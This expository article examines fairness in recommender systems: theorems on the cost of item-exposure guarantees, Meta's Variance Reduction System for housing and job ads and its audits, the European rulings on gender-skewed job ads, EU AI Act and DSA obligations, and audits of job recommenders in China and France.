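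Greenwood and colleagues call the favourable case "free fairness", but the theorem does not establish that users' loss ever reaches zero. Suppose the service adds a jazz piece that everyone values at 0.6, between their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0.2. Even with equal numbers of folk and hit fans, users now lose 18 percent of the value they would get without the guarantee, because the jazz piece is nobody's first choice and still needs listeners. Users lose nothing only if the items that need exposure are the favourites of enough users.

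A service should therefore apply a guarantee to its whole population and not to each market segment. If it required equal exposure among folk fans and again among hit fans, everyone would drop to 0.6, while a single guarantee across both groups would cause no drop.

### Why new users can lose most

A service knows little about a new user, so it may assume that the person has average tastes. Greenwood and colleagues prove that a guarantee to items can make this error far more harmful. They measure the harm by the price of misestimation, the proportion by which Uₘᵢₙ falls short of its value if the service knew everyone's tastes.

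Suppose a service has 20 listeners and three songs: a folk song, a hit and a novelty song. Every listener values the novelty song at 0.2. Ten are folk fans, who value the folk song at 1 and the hit at 0.1, and ten are hit fans, who value the hit at 1 and the folk song at 0.1. Six listeners, three from each group, are new. The service does not know which group each new listener belongs to, so it estimates that each values both the folk song and the hit at 0.55 and the novelty song at 0.2.

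| Expected value | Known listeners | New listeners |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee to songs | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Full guarantee, new listeners' tastes unknown | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Full guarantee, everyone's tastes known | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Some listeners must be sent to the novelty song, which gains an estimated 0.2 from any listener. The folk song loses 1 when a folk fan is sent elsewhere, but appears to lose only 0.55 when a new listener is. The service therefore sends all six new listeners to the novelty song before any known ones. This leaves the known listeners better off than they would be if the service had data on everyone's tastes.

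The price of misestimation rises from 45 percent without the guarantee to 68 percent with it. The theorem shows that without the guarantee the price is never more than 50 percent, provided that the service chooses well between items that look equally good, as it does here by tossing a coin between folk and the hit. With the guarantee, the price can be arbitrarily close to 100 percent, for instance if everyone's value for the novelty song is close to zero. Maximising the utility of the worst-off user doesn't prevent this, because the service is using the wrong utilities.

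### Tests on scientific papers and books

Greenwood and colleagues built a prototype recommender for computer-science papers on the preprint server arXiv. The users were authors and the items were 14,307 papers posted in 2020. The prototype scored each new paper by how closely the wording of its abstract matched any of the author's earlier papers. The scores were somewhat related to real interest, averaging 0.124 for papers that an author went on to cite and 0.041 for the rest. With no fairness guarantee for items, more than 47 percent of papers had practically no chance of being recommended to anyone, even when there were as many users as papers.

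In each of ten runs, the team sampled 200 papers and 500 authors and solved the problem for 50 values of γ. For comparison, they sorted the authors into 41 clusters with similar interests and took all the users in a run from one cluster. As predicted, users lost more from the guarantee in the like-minded groups. The loss was fairly small up to a γ of about 0.9 and then rose steeply, so a service might avoid most of it by setting the guarantee slightly below the maximum.

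The second predicted effect did not appear in the data. The team treated a tenth of the authors as new and gave them the average scores of the others. Misestimating tastes made the worst-off user much worse off, but this loss was smaller with a full guarantee than with none. The guarantee reduced the quality of the recommendations these authors would have got if the prototype had known their tastes, but their recommendations without that knowledge were already so poor that the guarantee could hardly make them worse.

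This result is consistent with the theorem, which proves that some set of preferences produces the extreme loss, but not that such preferences are common. Two further tests found some increase in the price of misestimation close to a full guarantee. One measured fairness by the sum of the logarithms of utilities, and the other by the total utility of the three worst-off users or papers. Both used only 20 papers and 40 authors per run.

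Honig, Oey and colleagues (2025), in *A Reproducibility Study of “User-Item Fairness Tradeoffs in Recommendations”*, repeated the experiment on papers and added a dataset of Amazon book reviews. They confirmed both findings, that item fairness harmed users less when tastes were diverse and that users with misestimated tastes were not harmed more by it. They also tested several recommendations per user and found that item fairness harmed users less as lists grew longer.

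Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, found the opposite. With one recommendation per user, a full guarantee barely reduced users' average utility on film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data. With ten recommendations, it cut average utility by 15 to 25 percent. Their explanation is that the later places on a list go to items the user likes less anyway, and if many users share the same favourites, the losses from moving exposure add up over all ten places.

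The set-ups differ enough that both results could be right. Seputis and colleagues guarantee each item a number of viewers, however little those viewers value it, which can be a stricter demand. In the two-song example with 75 percent folk fans, folk fans lose 27 percent under equal exposure instead of 19. Seputis and colleagues also require each item to be either recommended to a user or not, rather than recommended with some probability. Their film data has 943 users and 1,680 films, so when each user gets one recommendation, some films must go unseen, and the most viewers the system can guarantee every film is zero. Users then lose nothing from fairness, whatever their tastes, and part of the increase in their loss as lists get longer comes from the guarantee starting to have an effect. The loss also can't keep growing with list length, because a list as long as the catalogue shows every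 user every item.

### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

The result on diverse tastes looks fairly robust. It held in Greenwood and colleagues' experiments when they changed the measure of fairness, and again when items benefited from exposure regardless of which users saw them. The theorem covers only two types of users with exactly opposite tastes. Greenwood and colleagues expect fairness to items to harm users more where the interests of users and items diverge more.

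The assumption of known utilities is harder to defend. The misestimation theorem relaxes it for new users but still assumes that everyone else's tastes are known, and the test on papers treats text similarity as the true value of a recommendation. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies errors about all users in a model without a guarantee to items. Suppose 100 of 1,000 listeners prefer folk and the rest prefer hits, and the service identifies each listener's taste correctly 80 percent of the time. It labels 80 folk fans and 180 hit fans as folk fans. Most people with that label prefer hits, so a service that maximizes the number of satisfied listeners shows everyone hits. Folk then gets no exposure, even though a tenth of the listeners prefer it. In such a case, better data on tastes might help folk musicians even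 without a guarantee.

Under max-min fairness, the price depends only on the worst-off user. A guarantee that lowers one user's utility by 40 percent therefore has the same price as one that lowers every user's utility by 40 percent, though a company would hardly regard the two as equivalent. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) offers an alternative that counts everyone's utility but gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Protecting the worst-off individual also does not make outcomes equal across groups. Seputis and colleagues report that under such objectives, disadvantaged groups of users got recommendations 20 to 40 percent less relevant than those of advantaged groups.

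The model also covers only one round of recommendations. A real service learns from what new listeners play, which should reduce misestimation over time. But in the example with three songs, the new listeners hear only the novelty song, which folk fans and hit fans like equally little. The service therefore cannot use their reactions to tell the two types apart, and the error could persist. The model also leaves out benefits that a guarantee might have. Exposure might keep musicians in business, or listeners might come to like a song they would not have chosen.

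### What a proof can settle

A proof can set a limit that applies to every algorithm, including those not yet invented, whereas a benchmark can only show that the methods tested so far did no better. For example, if Mara and Tom both value the songs at 1 and 0.2, Uₘᵢₙ can never exceed 1 − 0.8 × Iₘᵢₙ. If a re-ranker gives both songs equal exposure and leaves the listeners with 0.6, no other algorithm can raise Uₘᵢₙ without making exposure less equal, so the service has to accept the loss to listeners, relax the guarantee or attract listeners with other tastes. A proof can also establish that a serious harm is possible even if no benchmark has found it, as with the new listeners.

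A service can't learn from a proof how diverse its users are or how often the worst case occurs, and a published theorem can be wrong. Haupt states that if errors are symmetric (equally likely for both types), minority content never gets more than the minority's share of the population. The folk example is a counterexample if the service is right 95 percent of the time. It then labels 95 folk fans and 45 hit fans as folk fans. Most people with the label now prefer folk, so the service shows folk to all 140 of them, although only 100 listeners in the population prefer it.

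*When Popularity Fails* (2026) derives a limit on how much utility users lose under a fairness constraint, but the derivation relies on an approximation that may fail for very small groups. The paper presents the limit as a description of typical behaviour, not a guarantee, and checks it against experiments. A music service with a few hundred folk fans among millions of listeners could not rely on the limit to protect those fans from larger losses.

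## Housing and job advertisements on Facebook

Since 2023, Facebook has applied a fairness constraint to a live recommender, at first under court supervision. Its owner, Meta, built the constraint to settle a US government lawsuit over housing ads. In this recommender, the items are ads and the providers are advertisers. The main concern, however, is fairness to users, because someone who never sees the ad for a flat or a job has less chance of getting it.

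### How an auction chooses an ad

An advertiser first chooses a target audience, such as all adults within 20 miles of a warehouse, and sets a budget. Whenever someone in that audience opens Facebook, Meta holds an auction among the ads competing for the space. This second stage, called ad delivery, is a recommender, because Meta predicts how each person will respond and selects an item accordingly. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

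total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software chooses the bid for each person.

Suppose the warehouse bids $2 per click for its job ad, and the ad has a quality score of 0.01. A model trained on past clicks gives Tom a 2 percent chance of clicking and Mara a 1 percent chance. The ad's total value is then 0.05 in Tom's auction and 0.03 in Mara's. If the best competing ad is worth 0.04 in both, only Tom sees the job ad. Over thousands of auctions, an ad aimed at everyone can be shown mostly to men, even though the employer never asked for that.

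The same can happen when the predictions are identical. If Mara's predicted chance of clicking is also 2 percent, the job ad is worth 0.05 in both auctions. But if a cosmetics company's ad is worth 0.06 in her auction, she still doesn't see the job ad.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found evidence of this second mechanism in *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019). They ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and aimed it at men and women alike. It reached over 20 percent more men than women. Women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it, so lack of interest does not explain the gap well. Competing bids from other advertisers made it more expensive to show ads to women, so software that sought the most views for the money showed the ad to more men.

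In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested how an ad's content affects who sees it by running ads for different jobs with the same target audience. The people reached were 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber industry jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for jobs with taxi companies. The team also made some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank picture but software could still read it. Delivery was still skewed, so Facebook's automated reading of the image must have caused at least part of the effect.

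In 2021 Imana and two co-authors compared how Facebook delivered ads for jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. For example, delivery drivers for Domino's are mostly men, while those for Instacart are more often women. Facebook's ad delivery reproduced this gender difference. The result matters for discrimination law because differences in qualifications could not explain it, as an employer might otherwise argue.

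### The settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development began the case against Meta with an administrative complaint in August 2018, according to the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. The government sued on 21 June 2022. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged that Meta's housing ads broke the Fair Housing Act, partly because the company's delivery algorithms relied on characteristics that the Act protects, such as race and sex.

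The court approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time. For housing ads, it stopped offering Special Ad Audiences, a tool that looked for people resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed not to let advertisers target people by protected characteristics. It also had to build a system to reduce disparities in delivery by sex and by race or ethnicity. If that system had proved inadequate, the U.S. Department of Justice would have taken the case back to court.

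Meta launched the Variance Reduction System (VRS) for US housing ads in January 2023. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, a post by Meta's vice president of civil rights, reports that the company had extended it to US job and credit ads by October of that year and was about to introduce it for housing and job ads in Canada. Imana and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The advertiser declares that an ad concerns housing, employment or credit. Meta also looks for undeclared ads of this kind and refuses to run them.
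2. Meta estimates each group's eligible ratio. This is the group's share of all the impressions that people in the target audience received in the past 30 days, from any advertiser. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person.
3. Once the ad is running, Meta measures each group's delivery ratio, its share of the impressions of this particular ad.
4. It calculates the variance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two ratios.
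5. A machine-learning model then raises or lowers the bid for later viewers to bring the ratios closer together, and Meta keeps measuring while the ad runs.

Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the target, not statistical variance. The metric therefore resembles those that compare a group's exposure with its size. If women have an eligible ratio of 50 percent but get 35 percent of an ad's impressions, the variance is (15 + 15)/2 = 15 percent.

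Meta uses the sex that users report. It estimates race from surnames, postcodes and census statistics using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy. The model that adjusts bids receives the latest variance and a row of numbers that summarises the viewer, but not anyone's sex or race.

In the first warehouse example, where Mara's predicted chance of clicking was lower, VRS could multiply the bid for her by 1.6. The job ad would then be worth 0.042 in her auction and beat the competing ad at 0.04. VRS could instead multiply the bid for Tom by 0.7, which would lower the ad's value in his auction to 0.038, so neither of them would see it. Both changes reduce the variance, but only the first lets Mara see the job ad.

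### Meeting the targets

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within 10 percent or within 5 percent, so Meta does not have to balance every ad. Ads with at least 300 impressions and ads with more than 1,000 have separate targets.

The consulting firm Guidehouse checks compliance. Meta proposed the firm, the Department of Justice approved it, and Meta pays it. Guidehouse issued five reviews between June 2023 and October 2024. The table gives the results of the fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), which covers May to August 2024.

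| Variance allowed | Target, 300 or more impressions | Achieved | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, and Guidehouse's own calculations matched the company's exactly. Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, however, so the match doesn't show that those totals are right. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse has limited means of checking them because it doesn't run test ads or see data on costs.

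Besides repeating the calculations, Guidehouse ran invented data through the process to see how sensitive the results were to Meta's choices. Coverage depended on the minimum probability required to assign a person to a racial group using BISG. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50 percent because it is common practice. It also found that the calculations left out some impressions, such as those where Meta didn't know the user's sex or couldn't place the user's postcode. In the real data, Meta beat its targets by more than the largest effect that such omissions and some undersized samples could have had.

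The noise added for privacy makes outside checks harder because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to it. Imana and colleagues write that Meta has not given the reviewer the noise settings, but Guidehouse states that the 2023 agreement on targets defines these settings. The settings are still not public.

### Why a balanced ad may reach no more people

Whether variance is the right thing to measure is a larger problem than whether the figures are accurate. Imana and colleagues identify three ways to meet the targets without giving more people access to housing ads.

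VRS counts impressions instead of people. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and Facebook shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the variance is zero because both sexes get 100 impressions. The alternative is to measure reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

Coverage also gives every ad equal weight, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Up to 19 percent of the ads with more than 1,000 impressions may exceed the 10 percent limit on variance by race, and the targets don't prevent Meta from choosing the largest ones. To estimate the possible effect, the team analysed about 33,000 political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes data. The largest 19 percent of these ads accounted for 79 percent of their 1.3 billion impressions, compared with about 19 percent for a random selection of the same number of ads.

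This calculation shows what the settlement permits, and there is no evidence that Meta neglected ads with more impressions. In Guidehouse's figures, coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider set, whereas neglect would have made it lower. But a category that starts at 1,000 impressions could still hide poor results for ads with a million. Imana and colleagues therefore recommend separate targets for several ranges of impressions.

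The third possibility is levelling down, which means reducing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. VRS does this when it lowers the bid for Tom, and some mitigation methods did this too in offline tests. The settlement has no rule against reducing the total number of people who see an ad.

*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for legal advocates based on this research, adds that VRS does not address combinations of characteristics. If half the impressions of an ad go to Black men and half to white women, the ad is balanced by sex and by race, but no Black woman has seen it.

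Ebadolahi also wants targets that don't depend on earlier ad delivery, but the eligible ratio is a share of past impressions. If an audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the men saw 30 ads each last month and the women 20, the women's eligible ratio is 40 percent. An ad that gives women 40 percent of its impressions then counts as balanced. This baseline can be defended because it reflects how much time people spend on Facebook, but it also carries over any effect of advertisers paying more to reach women.

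### Running the same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues then tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which should switch VRS on, and once undeclared. None of the six ads was about housing, because Meta may reject an undeclared housing ad. They were for golf, insurance, a financial product, two universities and a hair product associated with Black women.

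The team built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's public voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and averaged about 1,500 impressions. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the team chose Black people from some media markets and white people from others, then inferred viewers' race from the market where the ad appeared. Combining six ads, two characteristics and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

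Without VRS, variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs. With VRS, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Variance by gender needed less correction, since it was already below 5 percent in 15 of 18 pairs without VRS.

The baseline for these figures is partly circular. The team could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so it used the average delivery ratios of the ads with VRS, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. But an independent check supports the estimate. Meta could match only some of the names in the voter records to Facebook accounts. Of the people it matched, 43 percent were Black, compared with 42 percent in the estimated baseline, and 45 percent were men, the same as in the baseline.

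In a small test, VRS worked much less well outside housing. The team reran the hair-product ad, declaring it as an employment or a credit ad.

| How the ad was declared | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| Not declared (no VRS) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

With a baseline of 42 percent, the employment and credit versions had a variance of about 13 to 18 percent, well above the limit for most housing ads. The settlement sets no targets for these categories because Meta added them voluntarily. The test used a single ad and three audiences, so the figures may not apply to real vacancies. They are still a reason to doubt that the success with housing ads extends to job ads. Meta could resolve this doubt by publishing coverage for job ads.

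### What advertisers paid

Across the 36 pairs, ads with VRS reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 different people rose by 12 percent. An estate agent who spends $1,000 on an ad would reach 100,000 people at $10 per 1,000, but only about 89,000 at $11.20. The agent would not know why, since Meta doesn't report the adjustments that VRS makes to bids.

For the hair-product ad, the team compared reach by race in three pairs and by gender in another three. In four of the six, both groups had lower reach with VRS, which is the clearest form of levelling down. In a fifth, one group's reach fell substantially and the other's did not rise by a similar amount.

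There are two reasons for caution about the exact figures. The team showed the two versions of an ad to different audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers could have differed. Repeating each test on three audiences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The comparison also measures the combined effect of everything that changes when an advertiser declares a housing ad. Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, a guide for developers, lists further restrictions on ads in these special categories, including limits on targeting by age, gender and location. The team kept the targeting the same in both versions, but could not see whether the declaration affected delivery in some other way.

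The extra cost of VRS appears to be avoidable, unlike part of the loss in the mathematical model of item fairness. Imana and colleagues compared VRS with budget-splitting, a simple alternative. They divided $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a single $20 campaign with VRS for the combined audience. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, budget-splitting reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person.

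Budget-splitting also has limits, and its designers present it as an example of what is possible, not a finished solution. Equal spending doesn't guarantee equal exposure. If it costs $20 to reach 1,000 women and $10 to reach 1,000 men, an equal split reaches twice as many men as women. Splitting a budget by race would usually require Meta to sort individuals by its own estimates of their race, because few advertisers know the race of the people in their audience. The bidding model in VRS avoids sorting individuals this way.

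Imana and colleagues also suggest requiring that a fairness measure not reduce an ad's total impressions, or making Meta bear part of the cost. Another proposal is to let users turn off relevance predictions for housing, job and credit ads. That would remove the skew caused by predicted clicks, but the warehouse would still lose the auction to show Mara its ad if a cosmetics company was willing to pay more.

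### Meta's position and the end of the settlement

Austin presents VRS as part of a longer effort that also includes limits on how advertisers can target housing, job and credit ads. He concedes that approaches to fairness in advertising are still evolving, but argues that Meta can't wait for consensus while past unequal treatment still affects people's economic opportunities. He reports that the first two external reviews confirmed compliance. His post predates the study by Imana and colleagues, and Meta does not appear to have published a detailed reply to their findings on cost and reach.

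Court supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. The original term was shorter, but in January 2023 the parties told the judge that it would run until then because they had agreed on the targets, according to a letter from the U.S. Department of Justice. There is no known announcement of a further extension or of whether Meta still uses VRS. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists no review after the fifth.

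Some of the related rules remained in force after the term ended. On 9 July 2026, ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, recorded a Meta policy that still required advertisers in the United States, and those targeting the United States, Canada or parts of Europe, to declare housing, job and financial ads. The policy covers only what advertisers do, so it does not show that Meta still corrects the delivery of the ads they declare. If VRS is still running, Meta may now be free to relax its targets without telling anyone. Outsiders could check by repeating the paired test, which used 72 ads with budgets totalling $1,440.

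### The Dutch and French decisions on job ads

In Europe, equality bodies have judged Facebook's delivery of job ads without a settlement or an agreed metric. Their decisions arose from tests by Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı that the group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to run them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, 16 October 2026).

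Global Witness ran such tests in the Netherlands, France, Britain, Ireland, India and South Africa. According to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, 91 percent of the people who saw the ads for mechanics were men. Ads for preschool teachers went mainly to women, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The results led Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French organisation Fondation des Femmes to file four complaints.

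On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job advertisements. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that, in the institute's view, Facebook reinforced stereotypes by showing women mainly "typically female professions". The institute held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent this.

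France's Défenseur des Droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. The complainants were Global Witness, Fondation des Femmes and the women engineers' association Femmes Ingénieures, according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*. The watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take steps to make job ads non-discriminatory and gave them three months to respond, as HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory* reports. Meta rejected the decision on 4 November, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

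The Global Witness evidence shows who saw the ads more clearly than why they saw them. The group did not ask for a male or female audience, so Facebook's delivery produced the skew. But the published shares do not separate the effect of predicted clicks from that of the price of showing ads to women. Men and women may also use Facebook in different numbers in some of the countries, though this alone cannot explain a 91 percent share in a country where women make up a substantial part of Facebook's users. Under the Dutch institute's reasoning, Meta can be responsible for the result without intending it or knowing about it.

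Meta's restrictions on advertisers do not address this complaint either. When it launched VRS, Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups see an ad even after it had removed targeting by gender, age and postcode. In its announcements, Meta extended VRS to the United States and Canada but did not mention Europe.

Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would, and neither is known to have changed how Facebook delivers job ads in Europe. In the October 2026 interview, Bannor emphasised that the Dutch institute had formally established the discrimination, and discussed similar risks on other platforms. The EU AI Act lists the use of AI to place targeted job ads as high-risk.

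### From an ad to a job or a home

Researchers have measured who sees housing and job ads on Facebook, how many people each ad reaches and what the advertiser pays. None of the studies or official reviews tracked whether users then applied for a job or viewed a flat, or what they earned or paid in rent. Imana and colleagues did not advertise a real home or vacancy.

A woman who isn't shown a Facebook ad for a warehouse job may still find the vacancy on another site, and if she doesn't, somebody else will probably be hired. The main harm may be that opportunities shift from women to men, rather than that fewer people are hired. The employer may also lose good applicants. Neither effect can be calculated from data on who was shown the ad. A skew that matters little for supermarket jobs advertised everywhere could matter a great deal for a flat advertised only on Facebook.

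Small audits can't measure these outcomes. If 1 percent of impressions led to a click and 5 percent of clicks led to an application, an ad with 1,500 impressions, the average in the tests of VRS, would produce fewer than one application. A useful trial would need large campaigns by many employers, with VRS switched on for a random half of their vacancies and a count of applications and hires by group. Meta and large employers could run one together, since Meta controls delivery and employers know whom they hired.

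## Job recommendation, a high-risk use under EU law

The Dutch and French bodies that ruled on Facebook's job ads responded to complaints about results users had already experienced. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that build or use certain AI systems, whether or not anyone complains. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, whose errors can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights.

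### Which job systems the AI Act covers

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its purpose. The list includes systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular those that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It does not include housing advertising, so a European case like the US one over Facebook's housing ads would have to rely on other laws.

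Annex III's entry on targeted job ads probably covers job boards that recommend vacancies, although it does not mention them, because such a board decides who sees which vacancy, much as Facebook does when it delivers job ads. A public employment service might object that it is helping job seekers, not recruiting them. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, points out that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile individuals, as personalised job recommenders do.

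### A duty to look for bias, without a set metric

Under Article 10, the provider (the organisation that develops a system or has it developed) must examine its data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. If the system keeps learning while in use, Article 15 also requires the provider to limit the risk that biased outputs become part of later inputs, as happens in a recommender's feedback loop.

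The Act does not prescribe a fairness metric or a threshold. Providers choose their own metrics for measuring potentially discriminatory impacts and must state them in the technical documentation. The US settlement with Meta, by contrast, set both a metric and numerical targets.

Technical standards may eventually narrow the choice. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, written by European standards bodies at the European Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

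Partly because of this delay, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and it is doubtful whether routine retraining would count. A private job board that launches a recommender in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

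The same regulation makes it easier to test for some kinds of bias. To check whether a recommender disadvantages an ethnic minority, a company needs data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law heavily restricts. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. Tests for gender or age bias do not need this permission, because sex and age are not among the specially protected categories.

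Equality bodies can also request a system's documentation through the national market surveillance authority when they need it for their work. The authority must obtain it from the company if necessary.

### What the Digital Services Act requires instead

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend user-posted content to the high-risk list. The final AI Act left them out. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers these platforms, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

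At least once a year, such a platform must assess the systemic risks it poses, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and how its recommender contributes to them. It must take reasonable measures against the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit. It must also explain the main parameters of its recommender and offer users at least one version that does not rely on profiling. The Digital Services Act does not prescribe a fairness metric either.

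Unlike the AI Act, the Digital Services Act gives outside researchers the right to apply for a platform's internal data, through the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. The platform can object that it does not have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. A team could use this procedure to ask Facebook for data on how much predicted clicks and advertising prices each contribute to the skew in who sees job ads.

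LinkedIn, which recommends vacancies as well as posts, is one of the platforms subject to these rules. National job boards are usually too small to be covered. Sweden, for example, has about ten million inhabitants, so a Swedish job board could not reach the threshold. Researchers who want to study such a board need its cooperation or have to test it from outside.

### Identical profiles on four Chinese job boards

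Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, tested China's four largest job boards from outside. They created 2,240 fictitious profiles in pairs of one man and one woman with the same education, experience, current pay and city, who sought the same type of job. The profiles in each pair differed only in declared gender and a name to match.

The researchers put both profiles in a pair online at the same time and saved the jobs recommended to each before using either profile. They then logged in to each profile three times, at two-week intervals, and each time applied for the top ten jobs on its list and received a new list. The boards produced 177,320 recommendations between July 2020 and April 2021.

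On average, 12.4 percent of the recommendations went to only the man or only the woman. That share ranged from 8 percent on one job board to 16 percent on another. The table compares what men and women saw.

| Men's recommendations compared with women's | Jobs shown to only one of the pair | All recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay | 1.5% higher | 0.2% higher |
| Experience requested | 7.2% more | 0.9% more |
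| Share from firms with 1,000 or more employees | 2.7 points higher | 0.3 points higher |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations less | 0.07 less |
| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations more | 0.02 more |

The gaps in the last column are small because most of the jobs recommended to men and women were the same. Advertised pay averaged about 206,000 yuan a year, and the difference between men and women across all recommendations was less than 400 yuan. The wording of the ads differed more. Ads shown only to women more often mentioned patience, carefulness or a particular figure or face as requirements, and flexible hours and maternity leave as benefits. Ads shown only to men more often mentioned leadership, night work and working under pressure.

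Two lists can differ by chance, or because a board spreads applicants over many vacancies, so the 12.4 percent does not by itself measure bias. But chance would not consistently give women more ads that list patience as a desired trait. Such differences already appeared in the first lists, when the boards had only the contents of the two profiles to work from. Since the profiles differed only in gender and name, Zhang and Kuhn conclude that the boards used declared gender to match people with jobs, a practice that is legal in China.

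The differences grew as the profiles followed the recommendations. The share of jobs shown to only one profile in each pair rose from 9.7 percent at the start to 17.6 percent in the last list. The gap in stereotypically female wording grew from just over 0.04 standard deviations to over 0.10. The gaps in pay, experience and firm size showed no clear trend. This is evidence of a feedback loop on live services, although a real woman who ignored the stereotyped ads might see fewer of them over time.

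The design probably underestimates some forms of steering. Both members of a pair had asked for the same narrow type of job, so the boards had little room to direct women towards other occupations. A woman with a vaguer profile might see a larger difference. The sample also consists of well-paid, highly educated workers in China's four largest cities, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or care work.

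### Preferences and the gaps in a French recommender

Real women and men differ in more than their declared gender, and some differences in the jobs recommended to them may reflect their preferences. Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Fairness in job recommendations* using MUSE, a recommender they developed with the French public employment service and trained on about 242,000 past hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. MUSE does not take a job seeker's gender as an input, and the employment service was not using it for live recommendations.

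The researchers looked at the job MUSE ranked first for each of 358,682 people registered in one week of 2022. They then narrowed the comparison in two steps. They removed people whose characteristics gave away their gender almost with certainty, such as those seeking work in occupations with hardly any women. For the remaining 234,145, they asked how much of the gap persisted between men and women with the same search criteria and qualifications. The model is

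Y = μ₀(Z) + τG + ε

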